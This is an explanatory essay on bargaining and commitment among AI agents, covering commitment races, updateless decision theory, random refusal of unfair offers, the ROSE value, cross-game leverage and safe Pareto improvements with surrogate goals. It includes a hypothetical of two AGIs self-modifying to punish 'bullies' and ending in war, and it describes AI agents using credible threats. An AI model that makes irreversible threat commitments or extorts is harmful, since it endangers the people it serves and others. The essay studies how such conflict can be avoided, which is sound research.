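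Now suppose conflict is a war, with payoffs of (−100, −100) in the bottom right cell. Demanding 60 earns 60 − 160p, and the two demands are equally good when p = 1/15. War breaks out once in 225 games, and each agent expects about 49.3. Both are better off than when conflict left them with nothing, because the prospect of war makes them demand 60 less often.

But this depends on each agent knowing how often the other will demand 60. Suppose each thinks the chance is 5 per cent, slightly less than the equilibrium value of 1/15. Each then expects 52 from demanding 60 and 49.5 from demanding 40. Both therefore demand 60 and get −100, even though neither made an arithmetic error.

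### Commitments that wear off

An agent that can still give way later may avoid the worst of this. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024) models bargainers who can always concede at a cost, so the strength of each side's commitment depends on what the other side demands. Suppose conceding costs 10. If Row demands 80 of the 100, Column nets 10 by conceding. If Row demands 95, Column would lose 5 by conceding, so Row's higher demand strengthens Column's commitment to holding out. In Dutta's model, the parties either agree at once on compatible demands or start with incompatible ones and reach a deal only after a delay and a costly concession.

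In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random, and a bargainer whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The bargainers begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement once one side's commitment lapses, so conflict causes a wasteful delay instead of a permanent loss. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms are.

When more than two parties negotiate, it also matters how many of them must agree. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold, and each declaration binds with a given probability. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. If a majority or supermajority suffices, every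 equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave out a player who demands too much.

People also clash less than theory predicts, at least in the laboratory. In Chlaß and Miettinen's ultimatum experiment, two players had 12 euros to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Responders who could commit first demanded about half, although purely self-interested responders should have demanded 10 euros. When both sides could commit at the same time, responders stayed even closer to half, and proposers also committed to about half, even though in theory they gained nothing by committing. In later rounds, both versions with commitments came close to 100 per cent efficiency, better than the same game without them.

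Allowing commitment therefore helped these people to agree. But when people divide a sum of money, the midpoint is obvious to everyone. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. Agents without such concerns, or with different ideas of what counts as equal, may behave differently.

### Commitment races

So far, neither side has seen the other's commitment before making its own. If Row can lock in its demand for 60 and show it to Column first, Column's best response is to demand 40. Row then gets 60 instead of the 48 it expects when both choose blindly. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, and would rather not find out that the other has already committed.

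Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this a commitment race. Agents in such a race have an incentive to commit before they learn something that would make them yield. He is concerned with agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences, regardless of whether somebody's bad behaviour created their options. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

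Who comes first in a commitment race depends on how much each agent had learned about the other when it chose, not strictly on clock time. If Column commits on Tuesday without knowing that Row committed on Monday, Column has not yielded to Row.

Two agents can end up in conflict if both commit in ignorance and cannot undo it. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into war.

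Two reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose Row and Column have 100 units to share, and Row can use all of them but Column can use at most 50. The product of their gains is highest when each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead divides the units in proportion to the most each could hope for, which is 100 for Row and 50 for Column, so Row gets about 67 and Column about 33. If Row has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Column to maximizing the product, Row demands about 67 and Column demands 50, for a total of about 117. Each thinks it is asking only for its fair share and that the other is a bully.

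Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to alter themselves can fail to see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. He compares their position to the centipede game. Both would gain if they kept learning before they committed, but each gains by stopping a little sooner than the other.

Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas a program can bind itself by changing its own code and can more easily convince others that it has done so. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against or have less reason to protect their reputations. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could have committed to it. He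 is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

Making commitments binding only after a delay would prevent some of these accidents, because Row and Column could discover that both had demanded 60 and then withdraw. But each would prefer the other to withdraw, so they might race to show that they won't back down.

### Deciding as if one had not yet looked

Column is at a disadvantage because it will respond to Row's demand and Row knows this. Some decision theorists have therefore proposed that agents be updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, even if it has since learned that a different action would serve it better.

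The usual illustration is a bet with a reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, but an agent that would refuse gets nothing on tails. Before the toss, the agent would have committed to paying, because that policy earns $450 on average. An updateless agent pays on heads without having made any commitment, because it still gives tails the same weight as before the toss.

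In the division game, an updateless Column can see Row's demand for 60 and still act on the policy it would have chosen beforehand. If Row can tell that Column is updateless, Row no longer gains by committing first.

Critics reply that this strength requires giving up the benefits of learning about the opponent. Suppose Column could study Row's program to find out whether Row will ever back down. If Column would act on what it found, Row has a reason to be a program that never backs down. If Column would ignore what it found, it may go to war with an opponent it could have known would never back down. Whether Column should act on this information depends on what sort of opponent it faces, and Column has to decide before it knows.

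Reasoning about Row can be as dangerous to Column as observing it. If Column works out what an agent like Row would probably do, it has made a rough prediction of Row's demand, and it may regret doing so. Column therefore has a motive to stop thinking early and commit based on first impressions. For example, it might demand 60 after three seconds' thought because it has a vague feeling that most opponents give way.

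If Column learns everything and decides afterwards which facts to use, it faces the same problem in making that decision. If its rule for choosing facts depends on what it has learned, Row can exploit that dependence. Otherwise, Column has decided in advance what to ignore, which is what an updateless agent does anyway. Column could avoid the problem if it knew exactly when a fact would be useful, since it could then commit to using the fact only on those occasions, but in a complicated world it rarely knows this.

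When two updateless agents meet, neither lets the other's demand affect its own, so they are back in the game where each chooses without seeing the other's demand. Each follows the policy that looked best given its initial beliefs, and those beliefs may be incompatible. If each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will demand 60, both will demand 60 and go to war, even if they see each other's commitments first.

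An agent can also be updateless about some things and not others. It might ignore opponents' threats but respond to news about the size of the prize. Critics accept that some such compromises would work well in practice, but they argue that no rule for choosing what to update on is best for all starting beliefs, and agents with different starting beliefs may choose differently.

### Would better reasoners avoid the race?

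Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed a related decision theory, objects to the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn. In his view, being updateless makes information harmless, because the agent responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted and so never has to remain ignorant. The only exception would be if another agent punished it merely for knowing something, and that agent should lose by behaving so perversely. According to his critics, he also expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to reach outcomes that could not be improved for everyone at once, for example by a logical handshake.

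His critics agree that an updateless agent can read whatever it likes, but they worry about its earlier choice of which facts may change its actions. If it chooses badly, later information cannot protect it, because the agent has already decided not to act on that information.

Under a proposal similar in spirit to Yudkowsky's, an agent playing Chicken should first try to coordinate on something fair, such as the shared coin toss worth 2.5 to each driver. If it discovers that the other driver has already committed to going straight, it should go straight often enough that he does worse than he would have under the fair outcome. If the agent goes straight with probability s, the committed driver gets 4(1 − s) on average, which is less than 2.5 once s exceeds three eighths. At that threshold, the agent gets about 0.63 on average, compared with the 1 it would get by always swerving.

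The reasoning is that choosing a decision procedure is itself a move in the game. If Column's program sometimes crashes into committed opponents, Row's author has less reason to write a program that commits, just as refusing extortion discourages people from writing extortionate programs. Column's program may also be running inside a simulation that Row uses to decide whether to commit. In that case, Column's willingness to crash determines whether Row commits in reality.

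Like refusing extortion, this fails against an opponent who committed without considering how Column would respond. Column then loses 0.375 and gains nothing. Row could also extend the idea by committing to punish anyone who resists. The most serious problem is that each side enforces its own notion of fairness. The two AGIs that went to war over bargaining solutions had followed similar advice, and each had resolved to make bullies regret their demands.

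These replies therefore require the agents to share some reasoning about what is fair, but the agents don't have to be near-copies of each other. Take the division game in which conflict leaves both with nothing, and suppose an agent is considering demanding 60. It thinks there is a chance r that the other agent reasons just as it does and will make the same choice. Otherwise, it expects the other to demand 40. Demanding 60 then earns 60(1 − r) on average, and demanding 40 earns 50, so the agent should demand 40 if r is above one sixth. If conflict instead leaves each side with −100, the agent should demand 40 if r is above one sixteenth.

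But each agent has to believe that their choices are connected, and think of this before committing. Two systems built by different developers using different methods may see little reason to think their choices mirror each other. Experience may not teach them otherwise. An agent that often negotiates in public learns that others treat it better when they see it being moderate, but this gives it no reason to be moderate when the other side will choose without first seeing what it chose.

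Critics also doubt that the success of conditional commitments in other games carries over to bargaining. These commitments work in the prisoner's dilemma because both players are aiming at mutual cooperation. Bargainers may agree that war is the worst outcome and still want different deals. Greater intelligence helps them coordinate, but it also helps each find ways to get a larger share. One critic compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which does not get easier as one improves.

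Some of these critics still expect intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, because fair demands are acceptable to more opponents and so are usually less risky than greedy ones. They are more worried about systems that become powerful enough for high-stakes bargaining before they are good at it, and that make commitments based on early, poorly founded beliefs. The developers of such a system might teach it things that seem safe for any bargainer to know, such as how to bargain as before while making failure less harmful.

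## Penalising unfair terms by random refusal or through a linked game

The two AGIs that went to war over bargaining solutions had each committed to refusing anything less than what it considered a fair share. An agent that accepts every offer avoids that war but encourages others to make worse and worse offers. To resist unfair terms without always refusing them, an agent can refuse just often enough that the other party doesn't benefit from asking for them, or it can accept them and recover the difference in another dealing with the same party.

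### Accepting less without rewarding the other side

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play four times after reading each other's code. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

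Suppose Column's program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that Row cooperates in all four. Row would get 9, which is 1 more than under mutual defection, and Column would get 14. Yudkowsky thinks Row should refuse, because anyone who could read a program that settles for 9 would never offer it 12.

Outright refusal is wasteful, though, if Column simply has a different standard of fairness and isn't trying to exploit anyone. Perhaps Column thinks the fair outcome is 11 for Row and 13 for itself. Yudkowsky suggests that Row could then accept a deal worth 10 to itself and 11 to Column. Both get less than the 12 each that Row thinks fair, so Column gains nothing by holding out for its own standard. Column can accept for the same reason, since Row gets less than the 11 that Column thinks fair. Both do better than the 8 they would get without a deal. Yudkowsky's rule is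 to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain one considers fair.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises this idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not treat as exploitative. In the example, Row's set would include (12, 12) and (10, 11) but not (11, 13).

The players still need a way to produce deals like (10, 11), which may not be among the outcomes on offer. One way is to refuse deals at random, because a small chance of no deal lowers both sides' average payoffs. Yudkowsky later described this version in *Project Lawful*, a work of fiction.

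### How often to refuse

Suppose Column proposes how to split 100, and both get nothing if Row refuses. Row thinks 50 each is fair, but Column offers Row 48 and keeps 52. If Row accepts with probability a, Column gets 52a on average. This is less than 50 if a is below 50/52, or about 96.2 per cent, so Column would have done better to offer 50. If a is just below that threshold, Row still gets about 46.2 on average, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing.

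More generally, let F be the share that Row thinks Column should have, D the share Column demands, and N what Column gets if there is no deal. Row should accept with a probability slightly below

(F − N) / (D − N).

In Yudkowsky's four-round game, Column demands 14 when Row thinks 12 is fair, and Column gets 8 if there is no deal. Row should accept slightly less than two thirds of the time, so that Column averages just under 12. Row then averages about 8.7, compared with 8 if it always refused. The driver in Chicken who goes straight three eighths of the time against a committed opponent follows the same rule.

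When Column proposes a split of 100, the rule gives these figures.

| Offer to Row | Row accepts just under | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 96.2% | 46.2 |
| 40 | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 10 | 55.6% | 5.6 |

If Row accepted at exactly these rates, Column would average 50 whatever it asked for and would have no reason to prefer a fair offer. Row therefore has to accept unfair offers slightly less often, and the reduction should grow as the offer becomes more unfair.

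The size of the margin matters if Column might meet somebody easier to exploit. Suppose 5 per cent of responders accept everything and the rest follow Row's rule. With no margin, Column would average 50.5 by keeping 60, more than the 50 from an even split. The other responders can prevent this by accepting a 60–40 split less than 82.5 per cent of the time instead of 83.3 per cent, which keeps Column's average against them below about 49.5. Yudkowsky argues more generally that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't tempt everyone else to change their idea of fairness.

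The penalty fails if Column can take a refused proposal to a second responder who follows the same rule. Column then gets its 52 unless both refuse, which happens about once in 676 attempts, so it averages about 51.9. Yudkowsky warns that the responder has to allow for such alternatives, which count towards N in the formula.

Row gets nothing if it refuses 48, so refusing is a threat in Schelling's sense, and Row has to bind itself to carry it out. Making the random draw in public also helps, because otherwise Column sees only a single acceptance or refusal and cannot tell what probability Row used.

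Row must also see the offer accurately. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a claimant who claims resources and a responder who observes the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, because a responder who was sure the claim was modest would ignore any signal that it was greedy, as in Ishii's example. Wolitzky finds that noisier observation makes conflict more likely. Repeating the game can deter greedy claims if the claimant also sees the responder's signal, but deterrence may be impossible if the signal is private.

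### What two sincere standards cost

A commenter on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, a forum post about repairing harm between agents, objects that random refusal works only if the proposer knows about it. The commenter argues that if Row can make its rule known, it could instead commit to refusing every unfair offer, and the randomness would add nothing.

Random refusal helps when both sides demand more than half. Suppose each insists on 60 out of 100. If the responder always refuses less than 60, both get nothing. If it refuses at random instead, it considers 40 to be the proposer's fair share, so it accepts the proposer's demand for 60 slightly less than 40/60 of the time. The proposer then averages about 40 and the responder about 26.7, so together they lose about a third of the total instead of all of it.

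The average loss falls quickly as the two sides' standards of fairness get closer. If each side thinks it deserves 52, the responder accepts about 92.3 per cent of the time and together they lose an average of 7.7. If the proposer thinks it deserves 52 but the responder wants an even split, the average loss is 3.8.

The proposer in that last case could get almost exactly as much by offering 50. It might still decline, because it thinks the responder deserves only 48 and does not want to reward a demand it considers unfair. It could apply the same rule itself, giving the responder 50 slightly less than 48/50 of the time. Some value can therefore be lost even when both agents act in good faith.

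Another commenter, on Yudkowsky's post, proposes a less wasteful rule, which gives each side what the other thinks it deserves. If both claim 60, each gets 40 and they waste only 20. But a player's claim then doesn't affect its own payoff, so Column could claim all 100, leaving Row with nothing, and still get 40. A different commenter therefore argues for keeping a penalty, however small, because some agents who are indifferent between two outcomes will choose the one worse for the other side.

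### A standard that threats cannot easily shift

Random refusal takes each agent's idea of fairness as given. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, which comes from forum research on bargaining, is an attempt to calculate a fair division in which a player cannot increase its share merely by acquiring a weapon. It assumes that the players can pay each other, that money measures all their payoffs, and that they know those payoffs.

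For two players, the calculation imagines that one of them goes first.

1. Row chooses an action or a set of probabilities. Column can see this choice and would otherwise give whichever reply is best for itself.
2. Row pays Column just enough to give the reply that maximises their combined payoff instead. Let S(Row) be the most that Row can keep for itself in this way.
3. Column then proposes that they both switch to the joint policy with the highest total, T. Row still gets S(Row), and Column keeps the remainder, T − S(Row).

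The calculation then reverses the order and averages the results. Row's ROSE value is therefore ½[T + S(Row) − S(Column)].

In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, T is 6. If Row goes first and defects, Column can get 2 by defecting too. If Column cooperates instead, their combined payoff is 5, so Row can top up Column's payoff to 2 and keep 3. If Row cooperated, it would keep only 2 of the total of 6, because Column could get 4 by defecting. So S(Row) is 3, S(Column) is also 3 by symmetry, and the ROSE value is 3 each.

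Now suppose Column has a button that reduces Row's payoff by 10 and leaves its own unchanged. An older method, the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), bases the division partly on how well each player would do if both tried to maximise the difference between their payoffs. The button shifts that difference by 10 in Column's favour, so the CoCo value moves 5 from Row to Column, leaving Row with −2 and Column with 8. The ROSE value remains 3 each. Pressing the button reduces the total by 10, but it also reduces what Row could get by maximising its own payoff by 10, so it doesn't increase what Column can keep.

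In the earlier example, the players can share 10, but without a deal Row gets 4 and Column gets nothing. The ROSE value gives Row 7 and Column 3, the same as dividing the gain from the deal equally. If Column's payoff without a deal fell to −100, equal division of the gain would entitle Row to more than the whole 10. The ROSE value would not change, because the most Row could take by going first is still 10. A player's ability to walk away limits what the other can demand, but how badly a player would suffer without a deal does not reduce its share.

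Threats that depend on the target's action are harder to resist. Suppose Row, when it goes first in the destruction game, can choose the policy "cooperate while I defect, or I destroy". Cooperating is Column's best reply and also gives the highest combined payoff, so Row can keep its payoff of 4 without compensating Column. If Column cannot make a similar threat when it goes first, the ROSE value gives Row 3.5 and Column 2.5. The threat is still profitable, but much less so than when it gave Row 4 and Column 1.

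Nobody has proved that this is the only reasonable threat-resistant solution for two players with many actions each. In games without money, the method can produce several solutions, so the players would have to bargain again over which to use. The method also assumes that the second player simply makes the best reply, which rules out the race to commit. Even in games where none of these problems arise, two agents will agree on the result only if both accept the method. Otherwise, they still need a way to handle their disagreement.

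### When refusal means war

Random refusal is a poor way to handle that disagreement if failure is disastrous. Suppose the 100 units are the benefits of peace between two states, and Row accepts an offer of 48 with the usual 96 per cent probability. It then runs a 4 per cent risk of war over a shortfall of 2 units. After 18 such negotiations, the states are more likely than not to have fought at least one war.

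If war is as bad for Column as for Row, Row can refuse less often. When war is worth −100 to Column, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 150/152, which leaves a 1.3 per cent chance of war. If war is also worth −100 to Row, Row loses only about 2 on average compared with accepting the 48, because the lower chance of war compensates for the greater harm.

But the rate depends only on how much war would hurt Column. If war gives Column 0 and Row −100, Row still has to accept a nearly 4 per cent chance of war, and its average payoff falls to 42.3. If war gives Row −1,000, its average payoff falls to 7.7, which means losing about 40 to deprive Column of 2.

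Row also has to estimate Column's payoff from war. If Row overestimates how much war would hurt Column, it refuses too rarely to deter the demand. If it underestimates the harm, it risks war more often than necessary. And even if random refusal works well on average, one refusal may destroy lives or other things that no later success can replace.

Row may therefore do better to accept the unfair peace and demand compensation in some other negotiation where failure would be less harmful.

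### Making one game's terms depend on another

Leverage here means withholding something the other player wants unless that player does what one asks. In an example from forum work on programs that read each other's code, two players face a prisoner's dilemma and then negotiate over $1,000.

In the dilemma, each player can put $100 into a machine, which then pays the other player $200. If both put in the money, each gains $100. If only Row does, Row loses $100 and Column gains $200. If neither does, neither gains or loses money. Afterwards, a coin toss determines which of them proposes how to divide the $1,000 and which accepts or refuses.

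Row puts in its money and adopts the following policy. If Column has also cooperated, Row treats $500 each as fair. If Column has defected, Row treats $700 for itself and $300 for Column as fair. Row offers those terms when it is the proposer and randomly refuses anything worse when it is the responder.

If Column defects, it gains an extra $100 in the first game but loses $200 in the second. It ends up with $500 instead of $600, so it does better to cooperate. If Column does defect and then accepts Row's terms, Row loses $100 and receives $700, so it still ends up with $600, as it would if both had cooperated. When both players adopt this policy, mutual cooperation followed by an equal split is a Nash equilibrium.

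A deduction of just over $100 is enough to deter Column, but fully compensating Row takes $200. A player can lose at most its equal share of the second game's prize, so a prize of more than $200 is enough for deterrence, while full compensation needs at least $400.

If Column accepts the deduction, this penalty only moves money from one player to the other, so a mistaken penalty does less damage than a mistaken refusal. But Column may dispute the deduction. Suppose it has defected, regards that as irrelevant and proposes an even split. Row thinks Column deserves only $300, so it accepts slightly less than 60 per cent of the time, and the players lose about $400 of the $1,000 on average. Linking the games has moved their disagreement about fairness to a game where they can lose only money, but has not settled it.

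A state could respond to an unfair peace treaty in the same way. Suppose Row accepts 48 out of 100 in a treaty with Column, and the two states then negotiate over trade worth 20. Row now considers itself entitled to 12 of the 20 instead of 10. If Column insists on 10 each, Row accepts slightly less than 80 per cent of the time. Column then gets 52 from the peace and an average of just under 8 from trade, slightly less in total than the 60 it would have got by being fair in both. This removes Column's incentive to demand unfair terms without risking peace, provided that the peace is settled first and does not depend on the trade talks.

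### Leverage across two branches of a coin toss

Only one of the two games needs to happen. Suppose the players submit programs, and a coin flip then determines whether the programs play the dilemma or divide the $1,000. The programs can read each other only if they are dividing the money, in which case each can work out what the other would have done in the dilemma.

Row's program cooperates in the dilemma. In the division, it treats Column as owing a debt if Column's program would have defected. The dilemma is a counterfactual branch here, but it affects the terms of the division just as an earlier game would.

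With a fair coin, Row expects an average of $300 if both programs cooperate and divide the money equally. If Column's program defects, Row loses $100 half the time, so it needs $700 from the division to bring its average back to $300. This is $200 more than an equal share, the same extra amount as when the games were played one after the other.

This match depends on the coin being fair. Let p be the probability of the dilemma and x the extra amount Row takes in the division. Row receives full compensation if

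−100p + (1 − p)(500 + x) = 100p + 500(1 − p),

which gives x = 200p/(1 − p). Column, meanwhile, gains $100 by defecting with probability p and loses x with probability 1 − p. Row therefore deters it if x is greater than 100p/(1 − p).

Row already gets $500 from an even split, so it can take at most another $500.

| Probability of the dilemma | Extra for full compensation | Extra needed for deterrence |
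|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $200 | more than $100 |
| 5/7 | $500 | more than $250 |
| 3/4 | $600 | more than $300 |
| 5/6 | $1,000 | more than $500 |

Full compensation is therefore possible only up to p = 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Deterrence works as long as p is below 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The forum post that introduced the example wrongly gives 5/6 as the limit for full compensation. At that probability the extra amount reaches $1,000, but the post does not account for the $500 Row already receives, to which this would be added.

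Between the two limits, Row can deter defection but can't recover everything it would lose. At p = 3/4, Row can take the entire $1,000 if Column's program would have defected. Row then averages $175, which is $25 less than if both had cooperated. But Column averages $150 instead of $200, so it has no reason to defect.

Here, Row is compensated only on average, and only if it values money the same way in both branches. If the dilemma happens and Column defects, Row loses $100 and has no division in which to recover it. If the division happens instead, Row collects payment for a loss it never suffered. Column's program must also accept a worse deal because of something it never actually did, much as an updateless agent pays the predictor $100 on heads.

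### Why leverage does not guarantee safety

Row's policy gives Column a reason to cooperate, but Column may not respond to reasons, so leverage doesn't protect Row's security level. In the version where one game follows the other, Column could defect and then refuse every division, leaving Row $100 worse off. Row could have guaranteed itself at least $0 by defecting and accepting whatever Column offered.

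If Row has no further protection and risks $100 to gain $100, it should cooperate only if it thinks Column is at least 50% likely to cooperate too. This calculation leaves out the second game, where Row might recover some of its loss.

Row needs less confidence in its partner to risk cooperating when the dilemma is repeated. Over 100 rounds, it could gain $10,000 by playing tit for tat with a willing partner, but would lose only $100 in the first round to someone who always defects. If Row cares equally about every dollar, a 1 per cent chance of finding a willing partner is enough to justify the risk. If it has only $1,000 and cares about proportional changes in its wealth, it needs a chance of about 4.2 per cent. Someone who cannot afford to lose $100 may reasonably refuse the risk.

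Row can remove the risk by holding collateral, which is something both players value and that Row can take without Column's consent if Column fails to perform. If the collateral is worth $100 to Row, Row can safely put $100 into the machine, because at worst it breaks even. Row would need collateral worth $200 to be as well off as under mutual cooperation.

Column gains $100 by defecting, so the prospect of losing the collateral will deter it only if it values the collateral at more than $100. A family photograph might therefore deter Column, but if Column defected anyway, Row could not recover its loss by keeping the photograph.

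Column needs protection too, because Row might take the collateral even if Column cooperates. A court, a smart contract or an escrow service (a third party that holds the collateral) can ensure that Row receives it only if Column defaults.

Resources that Row could take but normally leaves to Column can also serve as informal collateral. For example, if Row usually shares fairly, it can reduce Column's share if Column defects. This protects Row, but Column has to trust Row, the stronger party, to judge its own claim that Column defected.

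### Turning a wrong into a limited debt

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* proposes treating unfair conduct as a debt. The purpose is to repair the harm and prevent a repeat, so the wronged party should not begin by looking for ways to hurt the other. The post borrows from law the ideas of restitution, which applies when one party has enriched itself at another's expense, and damages, which apply when it has caused a loss.

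In the machine example, Column gains $100 by defecting and Row loses $200. Restitution of slightly more than $100 is enough to deter the defection, and damages of $200 are enough to compensate Row. These are the same two thresholds as before. Either way, the debt is limited, unlike the threat to destroy everything.

The post considers someone who could gain $100,000 by costing another person $20,000. If they could negotiate beforehand, the other person might ask for $60,000, which covers the $20,000 loss and half of the remaining $80,000. When negotiation is impractical, the post suggests allowing the action as long as the loss is reversible and the person who gains then pays the same $60,000, which leaves both people $40,000 better off.

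This requires a shared rule about which losses create debts. One commenter supposes that the $20,000 loss falls on a business whose customers left for a competitor with better service, and thinks the competitor owes nothing. The post excludes some complaints, such as one person's dislike of another's haircut. It gives governments a role in making it widely known which actions create debts and how large those debts are. Without a shared rule, a player could describe extortion as debt collection, and the problem of choosing a baseline would return.

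A public record of debts would let other players help collect them. If Column owes money to a third player, Row can refuse to make a deal with Column until Column pays. Column then risks losing deals with other players, even if the player it wronged has no leverage of its own.

Debts are harder to use when wrongdoing often goes undiscovered. Another commenter on the post points out that a thief who is rarely caught, and only has to return what he stole when he is, still profits. In the machine example with one game after the other, if Row discovers a defection with probability q, it must deduct more than $100/q to deter Column. Row cannot deduct more than $500, so the method works only if it discovers more than one defection in five.

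A debt can discourage harm but cannot always repair it, because no payment replaces a unique work of art or a life. The same commenter also objects that the examples give both players enough power to make their ideas of fairness matter. If Row alone decides how to divide the money and never needs anything from Column, Column has no offer to refuse and no later game in which to recover its share.

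## Replacing a conflict with a cheaper substitute

Random refusal and limited debts discourage agents from demanding too much. Under another approach, the agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, something less damaging replaces the conflict. Single combat, in which two champions fight and their armies accept the result, is a historical precedent.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, so even the two AGIs that fought over bargaining solutions could have made such a change.

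### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
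| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army, whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both arm, which leaves the four cells at the top left. These cells form a version of Chicken in which the countries go to war if both demand the desert.

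The countries leave the decision to two representatives, Alice and Bob, whose judgement they trust more than their own. The countries have no idea how Alice and Bob will choose, so they cannot tell whether a particular division of the desert would be better than letting the representatives play, but they can change the instructions they give them.

1. Each representative may choose only between demanding and refraining without an army.
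2. Each must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, at −3 for each side. The countries could arrange this through the representatives' pay.
3. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the matching one.

Alice and Bob now face the same choice as before under different labels. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get the same payoffs as they would have with armies.

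In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in one game out of 16, and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The countries don't need these figures to decide on the change, because it helps them however often Alice and Bob would have clashed.

The formal definition follows the example. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play a game Γ, and let u give the original players' payoffs. Let Γˢ be a game that uses only some of the actions in Γ and may give the representatives different payoffs. It is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every player and with certainty,

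u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)).

It is strict if at least one player has some chance of gaining.

It is hard to be certain that a substitute game is better than the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers somebody who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which option is better may depend on how Alice and Bob would have played Chicken, so a safe improvement has to come from a game whose outcomes one can match with those of the original.

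### Playing similar games in similar ways

Oesterheld and Conitzer match outcomes using two assumptions. First, representatives never play a strictly dominated action (one that is always worse than some alternative), and removing such an action doesn't change how they play. Second, representatives play two games in the same way if neither contains a strictly dominated action and the games are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

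The first assumption can fail if the representatives can make commitments of their own, since an action that an agent would never want to take may still be useful as a threat. The second can fail if labels matter. People often coordinate on an option that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. Alice might also demand the desert more readily when no soldiers are involved, even if her payoffs are the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any such context belongs in the description of the game, and they consider only games without it. This is a strong assumption about people, but a program can be designed to satisfy it by using only the payoffs.

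Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a safe improvement exists under these assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. Removing the dominated actions is easy, but it is hard to match the remaining actions with actions in the original game so that every outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces. If the players have m actions between them and l remain after the removal, the time needed grows roughly as m to the power l. In the Demand Game, m is 8 and l is 4, so m to the power l is only 4,096.

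Sometimes one side can make the change alone. In another example, two robots share a resource. The first can steal from it or refrain, and the second can guard it or leave it open. Each also chooses one of two projects, and they do better if they choose the same one. The first robot always gains by stealing, so the second guards the resource. Their owners then get 2 and 4 if both robots choose the first project, 4 and 2 if both choose the second, and 1 each if they choose differently.

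Suppose the first owner forbids their robot to steal but tells it to value the projects as before. The second robot no longer has reason to guard the resource. The same choices of project now give the owners 3 and 5, or 5 and 3. If the robots choose differently, the owners get 3 and 2, or 2 each.

The first owner could get 5 by committing its robot to the second project, but the second owner might resist that kind of pressure. The second owner has no reason to resist a change that benefits both owners and leaves the strategic choice as it was.

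### Surrogate goals

An agent that expects threats can give its successor a surrogate goal, something the agent itself doesn't care about, so that others threaten this goal instead of what the agent values. The successor must give in to the new threats as often as it would have given in to the old ones.

Suppose Column sends a program to play the destruction game, where Row usually threatens, "cooperate while I defect, or I destroy". Column designs the program to dislike Row burning 1.9 of Row's own money, which is harmless, as much as it dislikes destruction. Row can now threaten instead, "cooperate while I defect, or I defect anyway and burn the money."

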